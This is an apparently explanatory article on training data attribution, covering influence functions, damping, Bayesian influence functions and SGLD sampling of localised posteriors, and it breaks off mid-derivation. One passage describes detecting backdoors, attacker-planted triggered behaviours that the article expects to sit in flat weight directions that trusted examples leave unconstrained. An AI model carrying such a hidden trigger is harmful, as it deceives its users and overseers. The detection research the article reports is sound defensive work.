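# Using a distribution over a neural network's weights to ask what different training data would have done

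## The question of what different training data would have produced

In machine learning, training data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour depends on particular examples in its training data. Suppose an image classifier trained on 50,000 labelled photographs is given a new photograph of a van and assigns a probability of 70 percent to "truck". Would that probability have been lower without one particular training image, such as a van mislabelled as a truck, or without any of the photographs taken at night? Each question is about how a different classifier would behave, and nobody has trained that classifier.

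Some researchers approach such questions by replacing a single trained network with a probability distribution over networks and working out how that distribution would change if the training data changed. The idea grew out of an older tool, the influence function, and is easiest to understand after seeing where influence functions fail.

### Training, and the price of training again

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, written together as $w$. The loss $\ell_i(w)$ measures how badly the network with weights $w$ does on training example $i$. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so it is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent. At each step, the training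 program picks a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of their loss (the direction in weight space in which the loss increases fastest), and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Whoever runs the training chooses when to stop, and the weights at that point, $w^*$, are the trained model.

The direct way to answer the question about the mislabelled van is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the image, training again by the same recipe, and comparing the two classifiers. Covering the whole set this way takes 50,000 training runs, one per image, and there are $2^{50{,}000}$ possible groups of images. One run per deletion is not really enough either, because the random starting weights and the order of the batches also affect the result. *LoRIF* (2026) used retraining to check a method that needs less computation, removing 50 sequences, one at a time, from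 a training set of only 1,024 for the small language model GPT-2. Averaging out the randomness took 50 random seeds with 51 runs each, or 2,550 runs in all.

### The slope at the start of a deletion

There is a cheaper route if deletion can happen gradually. Give each training example an example weight $s_i$ and let the total loss be

$$L_s(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\, \ell_i(w).$$

Ordinary training sets every $s_i$ to 1. Leave-one-out retraining sets a single $s_i$ to 0, and removing the night photographs sets $s_i$ to 0 for all of them. Each $s_i$ can also take any value between 0 and 1, and the classical influence function is the slope of the trained model's response with respect to $s_i$ at $s_i = 1$.

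Statisticians studied this question long before anyone trained large networks. Jaeckel described the infinitesimal jackknife in 1972, and Hampel developed the closely related influence function for robust statistics in 1974. From 1977 onwards, Cook developed similar quantities into diagnostics for regression. The datasets were tiny. For example, a 1980 study by Cook and Weisberg had 24 examples and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method into modern machine learning.

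The derivation is short. Suppose training really does reach a minimum of $L_s$, and write $w^*(s)$ for the position of that minimum as a function of the example weights. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\sum_j s_j \nabla \ell_j(w^*(s)) = 0.$$

Now change $s_i$ slightly. The minimum moves, and the gradient at its new position is still zero, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $s_i$ must be zero as well. That derivative has two parts, because $s_i$ appears once as a factor and once through the position of the minimum. At $s = 1$,

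$$\nabla \ell_i(w^*) + H\, \frac{\partial w^*}{\partial s_i} = 0, \qquad H = \sum_j \nabla^2 \ell_j(w^*).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction around $w^*$. If $H$ is invertible, the implicit function theorem guarantees that there is a single nearby minimum for each choice of example weights close to 1, and that this minimum moves smoothly as the weights change. Its rate of change with respect to $s_i$ is $\partial w^*/\partial s_i = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i(w^*)$.

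The weights themselves are rarely what anyone wants to know about. So let $\phi(w)$ be an observable, meaning any number computed from the weights, such as the loss on the van photograph. By the chain rule,

$$\mathrm{IF}(i,\phi) = \frac{\partial \phi(w^*(s))}{\partial s_i} = -\nabla \phi(w^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(w^*).$$

Removing example $i$ takes $s_i$ from 1 to 0, so the predicted change in $\phi$ is minus this number. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains that when $\phi$ is a test loss, an example with positive influence is harmful, because more weight on it would raise the loss. The right-hand gradient is the pull of example $i$ on the weights, and the left-hand gradient shows which weight changes matter for the van. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian between them as the "resistance" of the other training examples.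 The other 49,999 images hold the weights in place in directions where the loss curves sharply, but one image can shift them a long way where the loss curves only slightly.

The formula is easy to check on a model with a single weight. Let $w$ estimate the centre of $n$ numbers $x_i$, with loss $\tfrac12(w-x_i)^2$ on each. The total loss is smallest at the mean $\bar{x}$ and its Hessian is $n$, so the formula predicts that dropping $x_i$ moves the estimate by $-(x_i-\bar{x})/n$. The true shift has $n-1$ in the denominator instead of $n$. For the numbers 2, 4 and 9, whose mean is 5, the formula predicts that dropping the 9 lowers the estimate by 1.33, but it actually falls by 2. With 50,000 numbers, the predicted shift is too small by only one part in 50,000.

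The saving is large because $\nabla\phi^{\top}H^{-1}$ can be computed once per test question and reused for every training example. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) compute this product with an approximate curvature matrix, then take its dot product with the gradient of each training example. Calculating the exact inverse is infeasible for a large network, since it takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations for $n$ training examples and $p$ weights. Structured approximations allowed them to apply the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

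### Where the derivation breaks

Koh and Liang first tested the formula on logistic regression, with 55,000 images of handwritten digits and 7,840 weights, and the predictions closely matched actual retraining. Logistic regression with a little regularisation is an easy case, though, because its loss is convex and has a single minimum, which an optimiser can reach.

A network with more weights than training examples typically has many settings that fit the data equally well, and the one that training reaches depends on where it started. The formula estimates how the minimum near $w^*$ would move, as if training had resumed from the finished model. Leave-one-out retraining starts from random weights and may reach a different minimum. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, call this the warm-start gap. It affects how to interpret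 the early successes, because Koh and Liang tested the formula on a small convolutional network by retraining from the finished weights for 30,000 steps, which is the comparison most favourable to the formula.

$w^*$ is also usually not a minimum. People stop training early to save computing time or avoid overfitting, so the gradient at $w^*$ is not zero and the equation the derivation starts from is false. That same convolutional network had trained for 500,000 iterations, and another 500,000 still reduced its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Deleting an image and continuing training from such a point therefore mostly measures the effect of the extra training. Bae and colleagues regard that effect as a nuisance and argue that the influence function is in this respect more useful than the retraining it fails to match. Their argument seems right for continued training, but it is weaker when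 the comparison is with a fresh run that stops after the same number of steps as the original.

The Hessian $H$ is also a problem, because inverting it means dividing by each of its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along one direction. A curvature of one millionth becomes a factor of a million, a negative curvature reverses the sign of the predicted movement, and a curvature of exactly zero means there is no inverse. Trained networks have all three. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) reported a spectrum bunched around zero, with a few isolated large values and some small negative ones. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) summarises the later literature as finding a few large eigenvalues and a vast majority of zeros. In *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks*, Cooper (2020) proved that the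 Hessian of a very wide network has zero eigenvalues at every point where the gradient vanishes.

A model with such flat directions is called singular, and two weights are enough to build one. Replacing the single weight in the averaging example with a product $ab$ makes the loss $\tfrac12(ab - x_i)^2$. For the numbers 2, 4 and 9, every pair with $ab = 5$ is then a minimum, such as 1 and 5 or 100 and 0.05. These pairs form a curve along which the loss is flat, so the Hessian has determinant zero and the classical formula is undefined. The question still has a well-defined answer, because dropping the 9 moves the best value of $ab$ from 5 to 3, as before.

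### Damping

The usual fix is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H + \lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This adds a constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue, so a flat direction has curvature $\lambda$ instead of zero. Koh and Liang used $\lambda = 0.01$ for their unconverged network. Later work, including that of Grosse and colleagues, usually also replaces $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$. This matrix leaves out the part of the second derivative that can make curvature negative, so $G + \lambda I$ always has an inverse.

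But damping changes the question. Adding $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue has the same effect as adding a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2$ to the loss, a spring that ties the weights to where they already are. The two-weight model shows what this does. Without the spring, the linear prediction for dropping the 9 would be a fall of 1.33. With it, the fall is

$$\frac{4}{3}\cdot\frac{3(a^2+b^2)}{3(a^2+b^2)+\lambda}.$$

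At $\lambda = 10$ that comes to 1.18 if training ended with weights of 1 and 5, and to 1.00 if both weights ended at $\sqrt5$. The two models make identical predictions, but the damped formula gives the same data point a different influence in each. The data also don't determine $\lambda$. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) treats it as a hyperparameter, a setting the researcher must choose, and *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) plots the influences in a toy network for a range of $\lambda$ values.

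Bae and colleagues worked out which question the damped Gauss–Newton formula does answer. It approximates the solution of

$$\arg\min_w\; \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_j(w, w^*) \;-\; \epsilon\,\ell_i(w) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2 ,$$

where $D_j$ (a Bregman divergence) measures how far the prediction on example $j$ has moved from the trained model's prediction, and $\epsilon = 1/n$ corresponds to removing example $i$. In words: start from the finished model, push up the loss on one example, and otherwise disturb the predictions and the weights as little as possible. They named the solution the proximal Bregman response function. For a small network on handwritten digits, influence estimates of the change in test loss had a correlation of 0.98 with this object and of −0.55 with retraining from scratch.

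Bae and colleagues think this substitute is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled images, which doesn't require the exact result of retraining. A commenter on an explanatory post titled *Influence functions* objected that interpreting a model requires knowing about leave-one-out retraining, and asked why the modified objective should matter. The reply partly agreed, acknowledging that the approximation would miss an abrupt change that some data had set off midway through training. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss the formation of complex circuits inside a network too. So the approximation is probably safe for the mislabelled van but not for the night photographs, because a classifier trained without them might have learned different features from early on, and a formula based on the finished weights can't account for that. Exact retraining is also an unreliable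 standard, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence*, because its outcome is so sensitive to the randomness of training.

### Bayes' rule for weights

All of this trouble comes from following one point. Bayes' rule offers a way to follow a whole distribution. It starts from a prior $p(w)$, which says how plausible each setting of the weights is before any data. The likelihood $p(z_i \mid w)$ is the probability that a model with weights $w$ gives to training example $z_i$. Multiplying the prior by the likelihoods of all the examples, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior, the plausibility of each setting after the data. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, the product of likelihoods becomes the exponential of minus the total loss, and the example weights fit straight in:

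$$p_s(w \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; p(w)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,\ell_i(w)\Big).$$

Setting $s_i = 0$ deletes one factor. What remains is exactly the posterior for the dataset without example $i$, with no approximation.

With the numbers 2, 4 and 9 again as data and a single weight $w$, the loss $\tfrac12(w-x_i)^2$ is, up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood of a measurement of $w$ with Gaussian noise of variance 1. Let the prior be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, which acts like a fourth measurement of 0. The posterior is then a Gaussian with mean $15/4 = 3.75$ and variance $1/4$. Without the 9, the mean is $6/3 = 2$ and the variance is $1/3$. Deleting the 9 therefore shifts the mean and, because there is less evidence, increases the variance. A single best setting of $w$ would show only the shift. The average of an observable such as $w^2$ depends on both the mean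 and the variance, so the increase in variance affects it too.

The larger gain is in singular models. In the two-weight case, with a Gaussian prior on $a$ and $b$, the posterior lies along the curve of equally good pairs and has less probability where the prior is small. The posterior average of $ab$ is well defined for any choice of example weights and changes smoothly as they change. It can be defined without choosing one pair as the minimum, determining whether training reached it, or inverting a matrix. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the Bayesian influence function as the derivative of such a posterior average with respect to $s_i$, which equals minus a covariance. The paper also shows that when the Hessian is invertible, the leading term of the Bayesian influence function is the classical influence function.

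The full posterior of a large network is generally intractable, and much of it may lie far from the trained model being studied. Kreer and colleagues therefore use a quadratic penalty of strength $\gamma$ to confine the posterior to the neighbourhood of $w^*$, and call the result a localised posterior. Damping adds the same penalty. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a rigorous understanding of how to set $\gamma$, even though its value is part of the definition of the distribution.

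## Building and sampling a distribution around a trained network

Researchers rarely sample the posterior at full strength. They multiply the loss by a factor $\beta$, the inverse temperature, which sets how much the data count against the prior. With $L(w) = \frac1n\sum_i \ell_i(w)$ for the average training loss, the tempered posterior is

$$p_\beta(w) \;\propto\; p(w)\,\exp\big(-n\beta\, L(w)\big).$$

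This is the ordinary posterior at $\beta = 1$, because $nL$ is the total loss, and the prior at $\beta = 0$. For $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the $n$ examples carry as much evidence as $n\beta$ examples would. With the measurements 2, 4 and 9 and a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1, setting $\beta = 1/3$ makes the three count as a single measurement of 5, so the posterior has mean 2.5 and variance 1/2.

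Kreer and colleagues temper the posterior because the effective number of examples in gradient descent training need not equal $n$. They tune the product $n\beta$ as a single number. They also think of temperature as a kind of resolution, because at low $\beta$ weights with a noticeably higher loss stay probable, which averages out the fine detail of the loss surface.

The localised posterior multiplies the loss by the same factor and adds the penalty that keeps the weights near one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, treat that penalty as a Gaussian prior centred on the checkpoint $w^*$:

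$$p(w) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-n\beta\, L(w) \;-\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

The checkpoint determines only $w^*$, and the researcher chooses the inverse temperature $\beta$, the localisation strength $\gamma$, the data used to compute $L$, and which weights can vary.

Researchers often have to choose which data to use for the loss $L$. The Pile, a large public text collection, is too big to process in full, so Kreer and colleagues used a subset of one million documents when they fitted a competing curvature-based method. They note that developers generally don't publish the true training distribution, which makes the choice of data one more setting. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use no training data. They want to detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker has trained into a network and can set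 off with a trigger. The person checking the network has only its weights and a small set of trusted examples, so $L$ is the loss on those examples.

Baker and colleagues vary the weights of one component of a language model at a time, such as a single attention head (a unit that carries information between positions in the text), and hold every other weight at its trained value. Kreer and colleagues let only the attention weights vary in most of their language experiments. Freezing the other weights makes sampling easier, but the resulting distribution leaves out any effect of the data that would have come through them.

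### Whether it is a posterior

The formula has the form of a posterior, with a prior multiplied by the exponential of minus a loss. Statisticians call any such distribution a Gibbs posterior, whether or not the loss is a log-likelihood, and Baker and colleagues use that name. But a prior should describe what was plausible before the data arrived, and this one is centred on weights that training has already fitted to the data.

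For example, training a single weight on 2, 4 and 9 gives $w^* = 5$. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the localised posterior has mean 5 and variance 1/4. If we delete the 9 from the loss but keep $w^*$ at 5, the mean falls to $(2+4+5)/3 = 3.67$, whereas retraining would give 3. The 9 still affects the mean because the prior is centred on 5, an average that includes it. With a weaker penalty of $\gamma = 0.1$ the mean falls to 3.10, and with $\gamma = 10$ it falls only to 4.67. So the localised posterior understates the effect of a deletion, and does so more as the localisation gets stronger.

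A Gaussian prior centred on zero would avoid this double use of the data. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, suggest reading the damping term of the classical formula as such a prior. But this prior can't localise the distribution around the trained network, because if it were strong enough to confine the weights to a small region, that region would be near zero, far from the trained weights.

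Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, offer a better defence of the name. They use singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical account of Bayesian learning in singular models. In that theory the posterior concentrates in separate regions of weight space, and learning from more data can shift probability from one region to another. Hitchcock and colleagues treat the neighbourhood of $w^*$ as one such region and call the localised posterior the "local Bayesian model" of the checkpoint. On this view the Gaussian only keeps the distribution within that region and does not represent a belief about the weights.

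This seems a fair description of what the Gaussian does, but a different $\gamma$ gives a different region, and the data don't determine which is right. The name "posterior" is also hard to defend once $L$ comes from a trusted set that the network may never have trained on. Keenan and colleagues call theirs a "probe distribution" at one point, and that is probably the safer way to think of all of these. The distribution describes how losses vary together when the weights move slightly from $w^*$, with a bias towards movements that keep $L$ low, rather than how plausible each network is given the data.

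### How far the weights can move

The easiest way to see the shape of the localised posterior is the Laplace approximation. It replaces the exponent with its second-order expansion around the peak, which turns the distribution into a Gaussian. If $w^*$ is a minimum of $L$, the peak is at $w^*$ and the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \big(n\beta\,\bar H + \gamma I\big)^{-1},$$

where $\bar H$ is the Hessian of the average loss. In a direction with average curvature $h$, the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{n\beta h + \gamma}$.

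For an image classifier, Kreer and colleagues set $\gamma = 10{,}000$ and $n\beta = 200$. In a flat direction, where $h = 0$, the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, whatever the data are. In a steep direction with $h = 50$, the data contribute $200 \times 50 = 10{,}000$ to the sum and the penalty contributes another 10,000, so the two matter equally and the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{20{,}000} = 0.0071$. Since most eigenvalues of trained networks lie near zero, $\gamma$ alone probably sets the width in nearly all of that classifier's 1,972,792 directions. Small deviations in that many directions add up, so with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each, the typical distance from $w^*$ is $0.01 \times \sqrt{1{,}972{,}792}$, or about 14.

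Keenan and colleagues build their argument on the same formula, which gives the weights little variance in directions where the trusted loss curves sharply and a lot in flat directions. An attacker wants a backdoor that leaves normal performance intact, so the backdoor should depend mainly on flat directions, where the weights can change without affecting the loss on trusted examples. Under the sampled weights, the loss on a triggered input should then vary almost independently of the trusted losses. They checked the prediction about flat directions in a toy model.

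The Laplace approximation can fail at a checkpoint that isn't a minimum. If the average loss has a slope of 0.5 in a direction with almost no curvature, then at these settings the centre of the distribution moves $200 \times 0.5 / 10{,}000 = 0.01$ downhill, which is one standard deviation. The exact localised posterior includes this shift, but a Gaussian centred on $w^*$ leaves it out.

The other is in directions where the loss is flat but the set of best weights curves. In the model whose prediction is a product $ab$, the best pairs satisfy $ab = 5$ and form a hyperbola, while the long axis of the Gaussian is a straight line. Moving a distance $s$ along that line from $a = b = \sqrt5$ lowers the product by $s^2/2$. At $\gamma = 10{,}000$, a move of one standard deviation lowers it by only 0.00005, but at $\gamma = 0.1$, one standard deviation is 3.2 and the product drops to zero.

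In this small model, strong localisation makes the exact distribution almost indistinguishable from its Laplace approximation. The Laplace covariance contains the same damped inverse Hessian as the classical formula, so sampling can improve on damping only if the weights move far enough for the loss to depart from a quadratic. In a network with two million weights, many small departures may add up to something noticeable at a distance of 14, but the formula alone isn't enough to tell whether they do.

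### Sampling by noisy gradient descent

Computing $\Sigma$ exactly would bring back the inverse Hessian. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011, needs only gradients. It starts at $w^*$ and repeats the update

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(\frac{n\beta}{m}\sum_{k\in B_t}\nabla \ell_k(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t .$$

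At each step the program draws a random batch $B_t$ of $m$ examples, averages their gradients and multiplies the result by $n\beta$. It adds the gradient of a penalty that pulls the weights towards $w^*$ more strongly the further away they are, and subtracts $\epsilon/2$ times the sum from the weights. Then it adds independent Gaussian noise $\eta_t$ with variance $\epsilon$ to each weight. Without the noise this would be ordinary training with a penalty, and the weights would settle at a minimum. The noise keeps them moving, and for small steps the time they spend in each region is roughly proportional to its probability.

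In a flat direction, each step multiplies the displacement from $w^*$ by $1 - \epsilon\gamma/2$ and adds noise of variance $\epsilon$. The two effects balance when the variance reaches $1/\big(\gamma(1-\epsilon\gamma/4)\big)$, which is close to the intended $1/\gamma$ if $\epsilon\gamma$ is small. For their classifier, Kreer and colleagues set $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ and $\gamma = 10{,}000$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.0101 instead of 0.01. In a steep direction, the weights diverge when $\epsilon(n\beta h + \gamma)$ exceeds 4, because each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last one did. At these settings, that happens above an average curvature of 1,950.

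Computing the gradient on a batch adds noise that the formula for the target distribution doesn't account for. Because $n\beta$ multiplies the gradient, it also multiplies this noise. With $n\beta = 200$ and batches of 1,024 images, the batch noise in a given direction is smaller than the deliberately added noise as long as the gradients of individual images in that direction have a standard deviation below about 100. At the same step size with $n\beta = 47{,}500$, the full number of images, that limit would drop to about 0.4. A high temperature therefore makes the distribution much easier to sample, which is a practical reason to choose one, separate from any argument about effective sample size.

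At each draw in a chain (one run of the sampler), the program records the loss on every training example and test question of interest. Researchers usually run several chains, which differ only in their random batches and noise, and pool the results. They may also discard the first steps of each chain as burn-in, since a chain that has just left $w^*$ hasn't yet spread out. In the algorithm of Kreer and colleagues, every chain starts from the same point, so agreement between chains is weaker evidence than if they had started far apart, because chains that have barely moved will also agree.

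A single step size $\epsilon$ also has to suit every direction. The steepest direction limits how large $\epsilon$ can be, so the flattest takes many steps to explore. Preconditioning gives each weight its own step size. The common version keeps a running average $v$ of each weight's squared gradient, as the optimiser RMSProp does, and sets that weight's step size to $\epsilon/(\sqrt{v}+a)$, where $a$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It rescales the noise to match, so weights with small gradients get larger step sizes and more noise.

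### What the published settings imply

Kreer and colleagues list the following settings for their main experiments. The last two columns follow from the others by the Laplace formula.

| Network and data | $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Chains × draws | Burn-in steps | Standard deviation in a flat direction | Curvature at which data and penalty balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 images | 200 | 10,000 | 4 × 100 | 0 | 0.010 | 50 |
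| Inception-v1, ImageNet images | 10 | 1,000 | 15 × 1,000 | 10 | 0.032 | 100 |
| Pythia-2.8B, Pile text | 2,000 | 7,000 | 5 × 1,000 | 100 | 0.012 | 3.5 |
| Pythia models of several sizes, Pile text | 30 | 300 | 4 × 500 | 0 | 0.058 | 10 |
| Pythia-14M, fine-tuned on Wikipedia | 800 | 50,000 | 4 × 300 | 150 | 0.0045 | 62.5 |

The attribution experiments used 47,500 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. Setting $n\beta = 200$ makes $\beta$ about 0.0042, so all the images together count as much as 200 would at $\beta = 1$. For ImageNet, which has over a million images, the equivalent setting is $n\beta = 10$. If the CIFAR-10 experiments had used $\beta = 1$ and the same $\gamma$, the standard deviation in the steep direction with curvature 50 would have been 0.00065, about one eleventh of its value in the sampled distribution.

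With these values, the data constrain the weights far more weakly than they would under Bayes' rule, while the penalty constrains them strongly. The values can still be useful for predicting the effects of data, but they are hard to justify as the result of Bayesian updating on the training set.

Chain length also matters. In a flat direction of the CIFAR-10 run, plain SGLD keeps 95 percent of the previous displacement at each step. Neighbouring draws are so alike that 100 of them estimate an average only about as well as 2.6 independent draws would, or roughly ten over the four chains. In the run that compares Pythia language models of different sizes, the step size is $5\times10^{-6}$ and $\gamma$ is 300, so a displacement takes about 920 steps to shrink by half. The chains last only 500 steps, by which point the variance in a flat direction has reached 53 percent of its target. Earlier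 draws, which have even less variance, count equally in the result.

This arithmetic applies to the plain update. Kreer and colleagues found that preconditioned versions gave better results over a wider range of settings, and preconditioning would change how fast each weight moves. They also report interpretable results for large models with even shorter chains. Short chains may well be useful, then, but the distribution behind their results isn't quite the one in the formula, since it also depends on the step size and when the researcher stopped.

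### Checking samplers against known answers

Mathematicians have proved that SGLD converges for some kinds of distribution, but distributions over a neural network's weights are probably not among them. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, explain that the usual proofs require the gradient to grow at most linearly as the weights get larger. They show that this condition fails for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in sequence. The loss of a network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so with two or more layers the gradient grows faster than linearly. Earlier work had shown that discretised Langevin sampling diverges in that case.

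The product model $ab$, the smallest deep linear network, shows why this may matter less than it seems. Its gradient grows with the cube of the weights, so at $n\beta = 200$, $\gamma = 10{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, a chain that reached $a = b = 45$ would diverge, overshooting by more at every step. But a chain that starts at $a = b = 2.24$ with a spread of about 0.01 has practically no chance of getting there. Something like this presumably explains why sampling near $w^*$ works at all, though Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the explanation as an open problem, particularly the question of what determines the region that a chain effectively covers.

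Without a proof, they tested samplers on a quantity with a known value, the local learning coefficient $\lambda$. It measures how quickly the volume of good weights shrinks as the standard rises. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\delta$ of the minimum is roughly proportional to $\delta^{\lambda}$ for small $\delta$, up to a logarithmic factor. In an ordinary model with $d$ weights, $\lambda = d/2$. The $ab$ model has two weights, but its good weights form a strip along the hyperbola with a width proportional to $\sqrt\delta$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 instead of 1. The estimate from a sampler is

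$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\big),$$

the average rise in the loss over the sampled weights, multiplied by $n\beta$. Under the Laplace approximation, a direction with curvature $h$ adds $\tfrac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$ to this estimate. That is 1/2 for a steep direction and zero for a flat one, provided $\gamma$ is small.

The exact value of $\lambda$ cannot be calculated for most networks, but recent mathematical results give it for deep linear networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland generated 100 test problems for each setting, with networks of up to about 100 million weights, and ran five samplers for 50,000 steps each, discarding the first 90 percent. Every sampler gave accurate averages at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where its average was accurate. SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning and a similar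 method based on the Adam optimiser were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and had less variable errors. They also ranked networks by $\lambda$ more accurately, and a correct ranking is often enough for a study.

Both preconditioned methods systematically overestimated $\lambda$ at less degenerate minima (those with fewer flat directions), and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. Plain SGLD was accurate at those minima but underestimated $\lambda$ at the most degenerate ones. Two momentum-based samplers did best overall, but the comparison covered only networks of up to about 10,000 weights, because computing the true $\lambda$ at a less degenerate minimum soon becomes impractical as networks grow.

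They prefer the RMSProp version partly because its failures are easy to notice. When the step size is too large, its loss shoots up or the program returns an error, whereas the Adam version gets worse gradually. In a test on a small four-layer language model, where the true $\lambda$ is unknown, the RMSProp version gave consistent estimates over the course of training. Plain SGLD did not, and it could return plausible but inaccurate numbers without warning.

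This is good evidence that local sampling can recover geometric information, but it applies only partly to data attribution. The benchmark used $\gamma = 1$ and $n\beta$ of about 72,000, so the data outweigh the penalty in any direction with a curvature above 0.000014. In the CIFAR-10 run that threshold is 50. The benchmark chains also started at exact minima, ran 500 times as long, and were tested only on a single number about the average loss. Data attribution depends on how the losses on two particular examples vary together, and a sampler could get the average rise in loss right while getting this relationship wrong for many pairs. Hitchcock and Hoogland also point out that deep linear networks don't show every kind of degeneracy that other models can have.

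### Choosing the settings

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports estimates of $\lambda$ for one trained model under different sampler settings. The estimate changed in proportion to the logarithm of $\gamma$ at each of several step sizes, so two estimates are comparable only if they come from the same settings. If the step size is too small, the chain hardly moves and the estimate is close to zero.

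One way to choose is to try many settings and keep those that best match real retraining. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* first used deep linear networks with known $\lambda$ to narrow the range. It then compared the Bayesian influences in its toy network with the results of leave-one-out retraining, for $\beta$ from 10 to 10,000 and $\gamma$ from 0.01 to a million. The correlation changed smoothly across the grid, and the paper reported the influences from the best point, $\beta = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 5{,}000$.

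The smoothness is reassuring because it means the good result didn't depend on one lucky combination of settings. But the correlation was used to choose the settings, so it isn't independent evidence that the method predicts retraining. Choosing settings this way is also impossible for networks that are too expensive to retrain, which are the ones where people most need attribution.

Kreer and colleagues found that, at least for images, a researcher can check the settings without retraining by plotting the recorded loss to see whether it has levelled off. They varied $n\beta$ from 100 to 3,000 and $\gamma$ from 1,000 to 100,000 on CIFAR-10. With 100 steps of burn-in, the accuracy of the predictions hardly depended on either setting, as long as the loss had levelled off. Oddly, the settings they list for the CIFAR-10 retraining experiments include no burn-in.

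The method has been harder to get working on language models. When Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on Wikipedia text, its accuracy depended strongly on the settings, and even the best combination from a wide search did worse than two gradient-based alternatives. They blame immature sampling practice and expect better settings to close the gap. They may be right, but the result would be the same if a small Gaussian neighbourhood were a poor model of how fine-tuning responds to data. To separate the two explanations, someone would need to show that the sampler is accurate on a language model, but the benchmark's language-model test had no known answer to compare with.

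Researchers are also applying the method to larger models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists $n\beta = 300$ and $\gamma = 50{,}000$ for a reward model (a network trained to score answers by human preference) built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with about nine billion weights. At these values, the distribution has a standard deviation of 0.0045 along a flat direction, and the penalty outweighs the data wherever the average curvature is below 167. The $n\beta$ is up to ten times that of one of the Pile runs of Kreer and colleagues and less than a sixth of that of the other, and the penalty is far stronger than in either. The values needn't agree, since the networks and tasks differ, but there is no rule yet for predicting them from the network and the data.

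### Distributions that come out of training itself

Other constructions avoid choosing $\beta$ and $\gamma$ by taking the randomness from training. Nguyen and colleagues describe three. The first saves the last few checkpoints of a training run and treats them as draws from a posterior, since the random batches keep the weights moving even late in training. The second trains an ensemble by repeating the whole run with new starting weights or a new order of batches. The third is for networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some units at each step. Leaving dropout on after training gives a slightly different network each time it is run.

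Each of these methods replaces the explicit settings with implicit ones. The learning rate and batch size determine how widely late checkpoints spread, and the dropout rate determines how much the thinned networks differ. Neither spread necessarily matches the posterior for any particular prior. Late checkpoints and dropout both stay close to one trained network, as the localised posterior does. An ensemble can reach quite different regions of weight space, and it has the advantage that training produced every network in it.

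The drawback is that these methods require new training runs whenever the data change. Nguyen and colleagues combined an ensemble of ten runs with the last five checkpoints of each, which gave them 50 networks trained on the full data. For each image whose removal they wanted to study, they needed another 50 networks trained without it. They limited the computation by using training sets of only 150 and 500 images. With the localised posterior, a researcher draws one set of weight samples using the original data and reuses it for every training example.

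## How a change of data becomes a covariance

One set of weight samples can serve every training example because the response of a posterior average to an example weight equals a covariance under the original posterior. The proof takes a few lines of calculus. Let

$$q_s(w) = p(w)\exp\Big(-\sum_j s_j\,\ell_j(w)\Big)$$

be the posterior before normalisation, for any choice of example weights. The posterior average of an observable $\phi$ is then a ratio of two integrals:

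$$\mathbb{E}_s[\phi] = \frac{\int \phi(w)\,q_s(w)\,dw}{\int q_s(w)\,dw}.$$

The weight $s_i$ enters $q_s$ only through the factor $\exp(-s_i\ell_i(w))$, so differentiating $q_s$ with respect to $s_i$ multiplies it by $-\ell_i(w)$. The quotient rule gives

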